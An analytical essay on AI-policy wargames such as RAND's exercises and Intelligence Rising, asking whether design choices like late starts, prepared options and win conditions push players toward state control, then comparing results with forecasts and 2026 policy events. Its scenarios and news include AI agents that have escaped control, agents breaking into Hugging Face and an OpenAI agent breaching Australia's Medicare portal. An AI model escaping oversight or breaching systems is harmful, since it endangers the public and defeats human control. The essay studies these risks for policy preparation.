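One person plays the AI in the AI Futures Project's exercise, so the designers also have to decide how many separate AIs that person represents. A commenter on one player's account of the Optimal China game expected thousands or millions of equally intelligent AIs with separate goals. The commenter thought even copies of a single model would have different goals, because most of an AI's goals would come from its system prompt and the software around it. They considered one to four AIs far too few and asked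 for a more decentralised run.

Kokotajlo replied that the game did contain thousands or millions of AI factions of similar ability, but that the top five controlled about 90 per cent of the world's computing power, money and access to powerful people. The AIs in OpenAI's data centres all had essentially the same system prompt and worked together. They made up 20 per cent of the world's AIs at first, and slightly more than half at one point. He thinks it reasonable to treat such a world as having one to four factions, plus many minor AIs that can cause trouble and give warnings. The public also had access to the most advanced AIs for part of the game, but this didn't change the outcome much.

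The reply is a fair defence of how the organisers ran the game. Computing power is concentrated, and nobody can act out a million sets of goals. But the organisers built that concentration into the game, so the players didn't discover it. A government that takes over a company whose AIs are half of all the AIs in the world deals with a large part of the problem at once. A takeover achieves much less if millions of AIs have different goals and owners, and good defences for ordinary users become more valuable.

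### How late the game starts

A short time frame can favour centralised answers, because a government can announce a takeover in an afternoon but hardening a power grid or building up case law takes years. Optimal China began about nine months before superintelligence, and the two turns of Robot Insurgency are a week apart. RAND also tells players to assume that the country is about as vulnerable as it is today, which rules out any benefit from steps that companies or hospitals might take to protect themselves before the crisis.

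Designers may choose grim starting points without meaning to. CSIS's *It Is Time to Democratize Wargaming Using Generative AI* argues that teams building a scenario tend to pick the worst terrain and the most frightening opponents, which pulls the game towards the worst case and skews players' decisions. The paper's argument is about military games, where the usual result is a war, but the equivalent in an AI exercise may be a race that only a government could stop.

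Two Moonshots provides the most direct evidence that time matters. Predd and colleagues found that players' recommendations varied with how much time they thought they had. But RAND didn't assign these beliefs, and players who expected to have little time often also had a different idea of what AGI was, so the deadline alone may not explain the difference. A more aggressive response also doesn't necessarily involve state control of companies.

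A short deadline does not always produce centralised answers. The players in Robot Insurgency had only a week and mostly wanted backups, stronger defences and targeted shutdowns, because the AI agents had already escaped. Participants in Ottawa had a whole day to discuss the world in 2030, and they suggested licences and international agreements. The starting point probably matters more than the length of the game. Central control looks most attractive when it is too late for slow measures but the dangerous AI doesn't exist yet, and both Two Moonshots and the AI Futures exercise begin in that period.

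Intelligence Rising begins much earlier, but its players often end up in the same position. Gruetzemacher and colleagues designed the game so that companies would race ahead and cause problems unless governments acted early on regulation or foresight. Most government teams didn't act early, which is a finding about the players, but the designers had built in the problems that followed.

RAND defends starting with a crisis on the grounds that AI policy will probably develop through crises anyway. A shortage of time is also realistic if AI progresses as fast as these scenarios assume. A crisis can also be a good moment to begin slow work. Shamir and colleagues report that the European officials in the FlowGPT games discussed using the attention, money and political will that the crisis brought to support lasting preparations.

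Organisers can also give players more time by asking at the end what the government should have done earlier, as RAND does in some runs. Players may still favour central control. When two of the Robot Insurgency groups looked back, they discussed putting shutdown switches into networked machines across the economy.

### Prepared options and the headings of a report

Players in RAND's games can change or reject the courses of action that their fictional staffs prepare, but in two hours it is much easier to debate a written option than to think of a new one. War games also give players "a strong bias toward action that runs contrary to reality", according to a War on the Rocks article. The format therefore puts waiting, or leaving the matter to companies and courts, at a disadvantage from the start.

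Shutdowns were part of the Robot Insurgency scenario from the beginning. In Smith and colleagues' summary of the first turn, the government considers military options against hostile states and shutting down digital systems to contain AI agents. The players then discussed shutdowns, but all four groups doubted that the country could turn everything off and wanted something narrower. The prepared material therefore seems to have influenced the topic of discussion more than the players' answer.

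RAND's reports then list key issues, capabilities and playbooks, and the government would usually be the one to need the capability or write the playbook. In Viral Uplift, Shenk and colleagues describe the playbooks as ways to address the issues with the proposed capabilities. A suggestion that needs no new capability, such as letting customers abandon an unsafe product, has no obvious place in such a list.

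Distributed measures can still appear under the headings. The capabilities in the Robot Insurgency report include backup systems for finance, food and health care, which thousands of organisations would have to install. The headings mainly affect who seems responsible for a measure. A player may mean that every hospital should keep a way of working on paper, but a reader sees another item for improving national preparedness.

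Of the nine exercises compared, the four in which players commonly wanted the government to be better at assessing AI are also the four that used RAND's "Day After" format. The format may have caused this, but so may the players' jobs, because officials who have to judge a company's claims would probably want the means to do so in any game.

Fixed assumptions also narrow a discussion, sometimes helpfully. *Violet Teaming in Practice* (2026) describes a pilot workshop on governing complex AI systems, in which experts worked through stories with defined roles, constraints and objectives. The organisers found that detailed assumptions reduced unproductive "what if" debates, and that the format led to more specific proposals. But in the FlowGPT games, the answer to "what if another company releases the same model?" made the government's leverage almost useless, so an organiser who rules out such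 questions needs to be confident that the answers don't matter.

It is sensible to ask what a government lacks in an exercise meant to prepare it. Girven says this is the purpose of the series, and RAND's lists serve it well. The lists are misleading only if read as evidence that people who could choose anything preferred state action.

### What a facilitator can judge in half an hour

In *Adjudication*, Downes-Martin (2013) argued that the usual ways of deciding what happens in a war game become unreliable when the game explores a new problem with little experience or data behind it. One main reason is that organisers treat adjudicators as impartial controllers when they are in fact the dominant players. The arrival of superintelligence is an extreme example of such a new problem.

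A facilitator can judge some moves much faster than others. If the United States tries to take over Alphabet, the facilitator can decide in one ruling whether it works, and everyone understands the result. If a player proposes a law making AI companies liable for damage, the facilitator has to guess how courts would apply it, how insurers would respond, and whether companies would then build safer products. With a dozen people waiting, the facilitator may give the law a small, vague benefit and move on. Players would soon learn which kind of move changes the story. I don't know of anyone who has checked whether facilitators do this, but the workload makes it likely.

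The Endgame leaves nearly everything to the game master's discretion. Teams have no resources to spend. If the OpenAI players want to release a new model, or the Chinese players want to attack American networks, they announce it. Players found it hard to tell what the game master would allow, such as whether they could build chip factories in the Texas desert and still do something else in the same turn. The lack of rules was a deliberate trade-off, because Phoenix had little time and needed a game that people could learn very quickly.

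*Thoughts on AI Safety Megagame Design* proposes limiting players with five resources: chip manufacturing, infrastructure, computing power, talent and capital. This would make players' options clearer and save the game master many decisions. But the game would then measure what large companies and states compete for, but not public trust or the quality of a hospital's backups. Players pay attention to what a game measures, so written rules can favour centralised answers just as a hurried facilitator can.

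Longer games don't necessarily relieve an overstretched facilitator, because players usually make more moves in the extra time. The player who found the facilitator of the AI Futures exercise overstretched had the same complaint about a similar game that lasted only an hour and a half. A second adjudicator would probably help more than extra time.

### How many rulings a finding rests on

Epstein (2026), in *Thumb on the scale*, measured how much the method of adjudication can matter, using 378 actions from nine games run by the Long Game Project, Epstein's own organisation. In these games, AI agents have broken into Hugging Face and investigators try to establish what the agents intended. Epstein kept the players' scripted moves and the dice rolls the same but replaced the original rulebook with AI judges.

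In one example, a player gives an action a 60 per cent chance of success and the 20-sided die shows 10. The rulebook requires a 9 and adds a bonus of 2, so the action succeeds. When allowed to set its own standard, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro required a 12 and gave no bonus, so the same action failed.

A panel of four AI judges changed 40 of the 378 results. The changes went in both directions, so the number of successes rose only from 271 to 279, and the success rate alone would not reveal most of them. Single judges that set their own standard changed 14 to 16 per cent of their own results when they ruled on the same actions again, compared with 3 to 6 per cent when they started from the rulebook and adjusted it.

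The exercise's conclusions held up better when they rested on many rulings. The conclusion that the actors adopt a condition on releasing future AI agents rested on 190 rulings. It held in all nine games under every judge, except on one judge's second attempt, when it held in eight. The conclusion that the next generation of agents takes up its predecessors' work rested on only 15 rulings. It held in six games under the rulebook and in six to nine under the AI judges.

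A condition on release is close to a binding rule, so the result can stay centralised even under a different referee. But Epstein's test used scripted moves, so it can't show whether players would choose such a rule. It also covered one exercise, used AI judges instead of human facilitators, and measured how much rulings vary, not which are right.

Epstein recommends counting the rulings behind each conclusion, which would be worth doing for Intelligence Rising. Whether an American takeover succeeds may depend on only one or two rulings in a game, while the finding that companies race rests on many moves by many players. The rulings on takeovers also came from three people who all expected Congress and the courts to resist, so any mistakes they made would tend to go in the same direction instead of cancelling out.

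Downes-Martin's other complaint is that designers make the players' decisions the main output of a game. Another War on the Rocks article likewise argues that much of a war game's value lies in how and why players decide, which is a good defence of games with few runs. If a team nationalises a company because the company lied about safety, readers need to know that reason to ask whether a good audit would have solved the problem.

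### What counts as winning

In Intelligence Rising, each of the most advanced AIs rolls separately for safety, and a single unsafe one leads to a bad ending. This rule makes it look better to have fewer developers. As an invented example, suppose each developer's AI has an 80 per cent chance of being safe, independently of the others. With two developers, the chance that both AIs are safe falls to 0.8 × 0.8, or 64 per cent.

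If safe AIs can contain unsafe ones, the outcome is ruinous only if every AI is unsafe. With two developers, the chance that both AIs are unsafe is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so the chance of a good ending is 0.96.

| Developers | Chance of a good ending if one unsafe AI is ruinous | Chance of a good ending if safe AIs can contain unsafe ones |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.96 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 0.99 |

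Each AI is equally likely to be safe in both columns, so whether fewer developers look better depends only on the rule. If a single unsafe AI is enough to cause ruin, merging three developers into one raises the chance of a good ending from 51 to 80 per cent. If safe AIs can contain unsafe ones, the same merger lowers it from 99 to 80 per cent.

The truth may well lie in between. Suppose a safe AI contains an unsafe one with probability *q*. With two developers, both AIs are safe with probability 0.64 and exactly one is safe with probability 0.32, so the chance of a good ending is 0.64 + 0.32*q*. This is higher than a single developer's 0.80 when *q* is more than one half, a threshold that stays the same whatever the chance that each AI is safe. Intelligence Rising in effect sets *q* to zero. If all the AIs share the same flaws, however, the number of developers matters much less under either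 rule.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that nationalisation, especially with international agreements, gives players the best chance of achieving the win conditions. They also wrote those conditions, and their conclusion follows partly from the game's design. If nationalisation leaves fewer separate developers, there are fewer dice rolls that can go wrong. They may still be right, because a superintelligence that nobody controls might do irreversible damage before any other AI could stop it. In that case, a single failure should be enough to prevent a win.

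The megagame essay describes two ways to end a game. Each team could have its own goals, with everyone else losing if the AI achieves its goals. The other teams would then have a reason to cooperate against the AI while sabotaging each other. Or the game could have no winners, which seems more scientific to the author but less satisfying to play. The author also wants the AI's power to snowball until it is virtually unstoppable "unless the entire world drops everything and fights them". Under that rule, only a worldwide joint response could work, so players who chose one would be showing that they had understood the game. RAND's exercises largely avoid this problem because they have no winners.

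### The guest list, the facilitators and the funders

Players tend to focus on what they know. In Intelligence Rising, people with technical backgrounds often concentrated on AI capabilities and research breakthroughs, while those from policy or business paid more attention to governance or markets. Over the years, the players also knew more about AI risk, which Gruetzemacher and colleagues say tended to focus the games on races and the difficulty of coordination. State control and treaties are the obvious answers to those problems. Players with other expertise, such as power engineers, might have focused on different problems.

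These are only impressions, and Robot Insurgency provides some evidence against a large effect. The players were mostly junior analysts in one run and all current or former officials in another, but both groups wanted targeted shutdowns and, by the second turn, cooperation with China. Still, officials and security analysts have a lot in common. According to RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI*, its hundreds of simulations have included policymakers, industry leaders, academics and international partners. Comparing how these groups responded to the same scenario would provide much better evidence than four runs. RAND could reasonably reply that officials' views matter most in a real emergency.

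The three facilitators of Intelligence Rising are similar in age, gender and academic affiliation, and they recruit new colleagues through their professional networks. They acknowledge that they steer the stories, both openly and unintentionally. They would like other teams to develop and run their own AI games so that everyone can compare the lessons. A version run by someone who opposes nationalisation would be especially useful.

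The Canadian government co-hosted the Ottawa exercise, and Cass-Beggs and da Mota thank staff from Policy Horizons Canada, the federal government's foresight organisation, for leading two of the discussion groups. Such discussions might naturally dwell on what governments should do, but one participant warned about superintelligence in too few hands, so the hosts clearly didn't prevent people from worrying about central control.

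Sponsors can influence a game too. Downes-Martin warns in *The Three Witches of War Gaming* that a game's director has to manage the boss, the players and the sponsor at every stage from design to final report. Some professionals advise having sponsors play the opposing side and never letting them adjudicate.

RAND paid for Robot Insurgency out of its own income and donations, including gifts made or recommended by Good Ventures, Open Philanthropy, Longview and Jaan Tallinn. Smith and colleagues state that donors have no influence over findings or recommendations, and nothing in the results suggests otherwise. But several of these donors also support work on catastrophic risks from AI, and they may affect which exercises get funded, since a donor who worries about rogue AI is more likely to pay for a game about that than for one about hospital software. It's less clear that their influence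 favours centralised answers, since Robot Insurgency mostly produced calls for resilience.

Intelligence Rising ran 22 of its games as paid workshops for clients. If clients had much influence, games for AI companies might have ended differently from games for students, but Gruetzemacher and colleagues don't compare the two.

### Rules that make central control harder

Some rules make centralised answers harder to reach. In Intelligence Rising, an American government that wants to nationalise a company faces an extra check. Suppose, for illustration, that an ordinary action has about a 70 per cent chance of success. A takeover that has to pass two checks with those odds would have about a 50 per cent chance. The facilitators came to favour nationalisation even though their own rules made it harder in the United States, which makes their conclusion somewhat more convincing.

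The game's rules also put treaties at risk. A new American president can abandon them, and the facilitator can offer each party a private chance to cheat. Treaties may therefore collapse sooner in the game than they would in reality.

In the second turn of the European exercises, a competitor publishes an open-weight model as capable as FlowGPT. This also weakens the case for control over a single company, because even if a government has taken over FlowGPT's developer, anyone can still download an equally capable model. Intelligence Rising has no such rival, because start-ups appear only as outside shocks. Which design is more realistic depends on how far open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones. If the lag is six months, control over the leading developer gives a government about six months to prepare everyone else.

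## Checking the answers against experiments, forecasts and events

Experiments with military war games show a way to measure how far a deadline or a scoring rule pushes players towards nationalisation, which nobody can tell from the rules alone. Forecasters have also estimated how likely a government-led AI project is, and in 2026 the US government had to decide what to do about several real models.

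### Games run as experiments

Ordinary war games make poor experiments. In slides for ISODARCO (2024), an international school on arms control, Andrew Reddie listed some of the reasons: games are hard to repeat, the sample of players may be biased, the white cell's rulings affect the result, and the sponsor may too. Organisers also tend to collect data incidentally and to treat their designs as intellectual property, which makes it hard for anyone else to rerun a game.

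*Next-generation wargames* (Reddie, Goldblum and colleagues, 2018) proposed a newer approach that gets around small samples by collecting far more data. In an experimental war game, the organisers change one feature, keep nearly everything else fixed, and randomly assign groups to the versions. Some groups are more cautious than others, but with enough groups, random assignment spreads the cautious ones roughly evenly. Any large difference in results between the versions then probably comes from the feature that changed.

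In *Wargaming for International Relations Research* (2022), Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider recommend war games for studying rare events, for which other evidence is hard to find. Schneider told the Hoover Institution that their definition of a war game includes consequences for players' choices. This complicates experiments, because groups that choose differently soon face different situations.

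### A crisis near Taiwan, played 48 times

Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Machine*, dealt with this much as RAND did in 1993, by keeping the plot fixed. They recruited 214 people with military, intelligence, government or academic backgrounds and divided them into 48 teams. Each team advised the US president during a fictional crisis in 2026, in which many small Chinese militia vessels confronted an American aircraft carrier and its escorts near the Taiwan Strait. The president's priorities, in order, were to protect American lives, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation.

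In the first move, the teams set rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. The researchers told each team, at random, that the weapon's accuracy was high or low and that its crew had a lot of training or little. In the second move, the president had used the weapon regardless of the team's advice, and a misfire had caused casualties among the Chinese crews. For this move, the researchers also randomly varied whether China wanted to escalate or keep the status quo, so the game had eight versions.

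China's behaviour affected what the teams did. The weapon's accuracy and the crew's training had no detectable effect, even though the game was about the weapon. This supports RAND's finding in Robot Insurgency that players wanted very different responses depending on whom they blamed. RAND's evidence was weaker because every group got the same information in the same order.

The weapon's accuracy may have affected the teams' choices a fair amount without the experiment detecting it, because there were only 48 teams. If they split evenly, each comparison set 24 teams against 24. If 12 of the teams with an accurate weapon had chosen some action, and 18 of those with an inaccurate one, the difference would still have missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

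The teams also differed in temperament. About 94 per cent of those that acted aggressively in the first move did so again in the second, while about 65 per cent of those that first tried to calm things down then became aggressive. So the choice of players probably affects the results, but the scenario also pushed most of the initially cautious teams towards aggression.

Lamparth and colleagues had three OpenAI language models simulate teams in the same game, with 80 games for each set-up. The models' choices were broadly similar to the humans', but GPT-3.5 matched the humans' frequency on only 16 of the 21 possible actions, GPT-4 on 10 and GPT-4o on 9. GPT-3.5's choices also depended on the crew's training, so a study without human players would have reported an effect that the researchers didn't find in people. Telling the models that everyone on a team was a strict pacifist, or an aggressive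 sociopath, didn't significantly change their choices. The simulated players hardly ever disagreed with each other.

These models are long out of date, and the researchers expected later ones to produce better discussions. But anyone who wants to replace human players with a current model should first repeat the comparison. The models' insensitivity to who was playing would be an especially serious flaw in a study of whether officials, engineers and campaigners prefer different solutions.

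### A test of nationalisation

Researchers could run a comparable test for AI by starting half of the groups nine months before superintelligence and the other half three years before, then counting how many groups in each half recommend taking over the leading company. They should count what players recommend before any facilitator decides whether it works.

Suppose 40 per cent of groups choose a takeover with the early start and 70 per cent with the late one. The organisers would need about 40 groups for each version, or 80 games in total, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting such a difference. That is a lot, but RAND completed 52 in the first year of its series. With the crossed design of Lamparth and colleagues, the organisers could also use the same 80 games to test the effect of the prepared options. Half of the groups with each starting date would get a list that includes a takeover,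 and the other half would get a list with compulsory audits instead of the takeover.

The result would show whether the design affects the players' choice, but not which choice is better, because players could be wrong under every version.

### A one-in-three chance of a government-led project

War game players say what they would do in an imagined crisis, while forecasters estimate what a government will do, taking into account that the crisis may never come. *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* (2025) describes a three-hour online workshop in which six professional forecasters and five experts on American AI policy estimated the chance of a government-led project. The experts' past employers included the Department of Defense, the CIA and the public sector divisions of AI companies.

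The question concerned "AIR-10", an AI system that makes leading researchers on AI algorithms ten times as productive. In principle, one could test for it by giving some teams one week with the system and others ten weeks without any recent AI, then asking judges to compare the results without knowing which teams had used the system.

A project counted as government-led only if the US government both decided when to start and stop developing the system and acquired the finished model. Strict regulation did not count, and neither did buying the model after a company had built it. Participants were asked to assume that someone in the United States builds the first AIR-10 by the end of 2035.

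The participants first made their own estimates of how likely a government-led project was. They then saw one another's reasons, along with data on 35 earlier American technologies, discussed the question, and gave final answers. The average of their median estimates was 34 per cent. Each participant also gave a range that they were 90 per cent sure would contain the answer of an ideal, perfectly informed forecaster. On average, this range ran from 11 to 61 per cent.

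The experts' average was 40 per cent and the forecasters' was 28 per cent. It isn't clear from the workshop why they differed. The experts may have understood better what the government can do, or people who have worked for it may overestimate its role. Forecasters have a better record on questions about the next year, but there is very little evidence about who does better over ten years. With only five people in one group and six in the other, the gap could also be chance. If the gap is real, it matters for war games because many players have careers like the experts' and may find a government project more natural than forecasters do.

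In the historical data, governments had led 78 per cent of the megaprojects, 57 per cent of the technologies with both beneficial and harmful uses, and 23 per cent of past AI breakthroughs. Weighting all five categories equally gave an estimate of 59 per cent, well above either group's average. Eight of the eleven forecasters raised their estimates after seeing the data, but generally not by much, and their first answers predicted their last ones very closely. By contrast, the facilitators of Intelligence Rising had the impression that one session could change players' beliefs a great deal.

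### Why forecasters expected less state control

The participants divided the 34 per cent among five forms of project:

| Form of project | Average estimate |
|---|---|
| A consortium of several laboratories | 14% |
| A contract with one company | 9% |
| A government laboratory | 4% |
| Nationalisation partway through the work | 4% |
| Legal compulsion of one company | 3% |

This is nearly the reverse of what happened in the exercises, where players often tried state control but hardly ever chose a single project. Four participants thought the government would prefer a consortium because it wouldn't have to pick a winner. Three thought the political climate didn't support nationalisation, and one pointed out that employees might resign in protest, which they can't do in most war games.

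The definitions exaggerate the contrast, however. The 4 per cent for nationalisation covers only takeovers that happened while the company was building AIR-10, so it is not an estimate of the chance that the United States ever nationalises an AI company. A takeover before the work began counted as a government laboratory, and one after the work was finished didn't count, although three participants thought the government was more likely to acquire a system once it existed. The 34 per cent would also exclude the usual American partnership in Intelligence Rising, in which the company decides when to deploy.

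The participants' views differ more deeply from what happens in the games on the question of speed. In games, a short deadline tends to make a takeover attractive. Four participants instead saw a short deadline as a reason to expect no government project, because AIR-10 might arrive before the government had organised one. One thought officials might not find AIR-10 worth noticing.

Five of the forecasters thought compulsion would become more likely if a military rival developed very advanced AI. Two Moonshots starts from roughly that situation. The forecasts cover futures with and without such a shock, while the exercises nearly always include one, so a low forecast and frequent takeovers in games can both be right.

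The two methods aren't completely independent either. RAND supplied the workshop's facilitator and forecasting software. The organisers cite the AI Futures Project's prediction of close government involvement by 2027, and a forecast on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, that gave a 13 per cent chance of a government project developing transformative AI.

### Washington withdraws a model

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its new model, Mythos, was extremely good at hacking. On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order that called for a "voluntary framework" for the most advanced models. Companies would give the government access up to 30 days before release (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). The order stated that it did not authorise mandatory licensing.

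Ten days later, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from the models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Foreign Policy In Focus' *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* (2026) reports that Anthropic couldn't filter users by nationality in real time, so it shut the models down for everyone. The government lifted the controls nearly three weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to more safeguards. The article argues that the restriction was hard to sustain while similar capabilities were available elsewhere. European officials had the same problem in the FlowGPT games once a competitor released an equally capable model.

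OpenAI then limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. It got approval for a broad launch in July, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Conner, who wrote that article too, is a critic of the administration, but the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) also concludes that the voluntary scheme was compulsory in practice. In October, Conner wrote that the framework was still unpublished, so it was unclear which models it covered and whether companies could share them with other governments.

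These events match several findings from RAND's exercises. Smith and colleagues expected AI policy to develop through particular incidents, as it did here. Players also wanted plans written in advance and officials who could assess a model. PYMNTS reported that Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, complained to Politico of "no hiring of experts" and an "almost vibes-based system" of approvals. Hendrix (2026), in *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*, describes the government as lacking a "playbook", nearly the same word RAND used.

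In 2026 the American government influenced deployment through an export rule, without owning the companies or running their research. This was a different form of control from the one in the games. American government players in Intelligence Rising usually failed to get a say over deployment.

Egan (2026), a former legal adviser to the National Security Council, describes the controls as "unprecedented" in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. Just Security had argued that courts would quickly block any licensing system without a basis in law. This fits the extra check on American takeovers in Intelligence Rising, but it also shows that the check doesn't account for workarounds. A government that can't lawfully do one thing may find another power that achieves much of the same effect before a court can rule.

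The workshop did better at predicting what would get the government's attention. Washington reacted to a model's hacking ability rather than to how much it sped up AI research. Participants had thought coercing companies was outside mainstream politics, but within a few months the administration went from opposing AI regulation to blocking a company's models. That shift is a reason to doubt low estimates of coercion's likelihood based on the political climate, although blocking a release is a much smaller step than compelling a company to build a system.

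Conner's main worry is close to Kokotajlo's. Because the rules are secret, the president could in theory misuse the government's power over an AI company it doesn't own, by giving the Republican Party early access to a new model before an election and refusing it to the Democrats.

### Voluntary audits and stronger bills

The government also tried a much looser approach. In late September, leading technology companies agreed to an accord that *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The president then set up the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*).

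In December, the task force and the six signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed on dates for the companies' safety measures. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that each company is to hire an outside auditor and form an internal safety team by 31 December. By the end of January 2027, each should have minimum standards for technical controls and aim to hold a board-level review. These steps are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

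This contradicts Intelligence Rising, where government players rarely made audits a priority. But hiring an auditor is easier than designing an audit, and the accord doesn't settle how the audits should be designed. The accord is closer to what the European officials wanted, which was a way to check what developers told them. Whether these audits provide one depends on what the auditors are allowed to see and whom they are allowed to tell.

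Congress has moved more slowly. In September, senators had proposed a bill for an AI "kill switch", a ban on superintelligence and a separate safety bill, but Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, found no timetable for a vote on any of them. By December there were three more detailed proposals. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, report that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models:

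- *The FRONTIER Act* relies on independent organisations to check models and sets no binding federal safety standards.
- *The MONITOR Act* also uses independent organisations, but requires approval before a company can release an advanced model.
- *The SAFE AI Act*, a discussion draft, puts government evaluators inside the companies. The government could also limit how fast AI capabilities grow and require human oversight of AI research.

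All three are centralised responses, because one regulator's decisions would bind every developer. They resemble the licences that participants in Ottawa suggested. None would nationalise a company or merge the laboratories. Hashim and colleagues mention no agreement with China in any of them, although a limit on growth in the United States could be the first half of one.

The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people, an idea that doesn't appear in the published accounts of the exercises. Members of Congress have more time than players in a crisis, but taking that time can delay action. Under the bill, the government could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most of the other measures would start only after 18 months, twice as long as the period between the start of the Optimal China game and superintelligence.

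### A company asks for limits

On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The companies would raise the limits over time, and would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that Altman and Brockman would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

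This resembles Plan A's rising limit, but with companies in place of governments. Companies in Intelligence Rising also championed safety early and cut corners near the end, so a proposal made in November 2026 is weak evidence of what OpenAI would do if it thought it was about to win. Still, most companies in the game did less than this without pressure from a government.

The proposal also has a verification problem. OpenAI suggests measuring AI by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Real companies have to agree on a number, while players in a war game can agree to stop at "human level" and let the facilitator say when they have reached it.

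### Australia finds out three months late

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The Australian government didn't learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister considered the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

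Players in RAND's exercises learn from the opening briefing that something serious has happened. But in Australia, the agent's developer was abroad and the government didn't learn of the incident for about three months. No response plan would have helped until officials knew about it.

The case supports the participants in Ottawa who wanted a reporting system like the one in aviation. It also supports the European officials who wanted thresholds, since a small breach with minor effects is easy to dismiss even if the next one could be much worse. In October, the Super Intelligence Force told American companies to report such incidents (Stan 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*), but that doesn't necessarily mean the Australian government will hear about them.

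A useful exercise could start with the developer instead of the government. One team would discover that its agent had broken into a foreign system and would have to decide whom to tell, while the other teams carried on without knowing.

### Why a match does not validate a game

These events are weak evidence that the exercises got a lot right. Players in hundreds of games have proposed so many measures that some were bound to happen, and most of the matches are with findings that nobody would have needed a game to predict.

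Suppose players ask for more government expertise in 95 per cent of well-designed games and 90 per cent of badly designed ones. Someone who starts out thinking that a game has an even chance of being well designed should raise that only to about 51 per cent if its players ask for more expertise and the government turns out to lack it. A surprising forecast that came true would be much stronger evidence. An example would be players foreseeing that the United States would use export controls to take an American company's model offline, but the published accounts of the exercises don't mention this.

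A match between the players' answer and later policy can also come from the game's influence on officials. RAND runs its games partly to prepare officials, and serving officials have played in them. If one of them later sets up an incident-reporting system, the game may have helped cause the event that seems to confirm its players' answer. Officials and players also read the same reports and share many assumptions, so they may choose the same policy without any influence from the game. And a policy that governments adopt can still fail, so a match is no evidence that the players' answer was good.

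The games' misses should be interpreted with equal caution. The US government has not nationalised an AI company, but teams in Intelligence Rising usually sought such control late in the game, when a company was close to winning. People disagree about how close the companies were in 2026.

Organisers could make their games much easier to check by collecting forecasts. At the end of each session, RAND, for example, could ask players for the probability that the government will take over an AI company or sign an agreement with China by a given date, and put the same questions to forecasters who hadn't played. If the players' estimates turned out to be more accurate, the players would have learned something from the game about the world as well as about the scenario.
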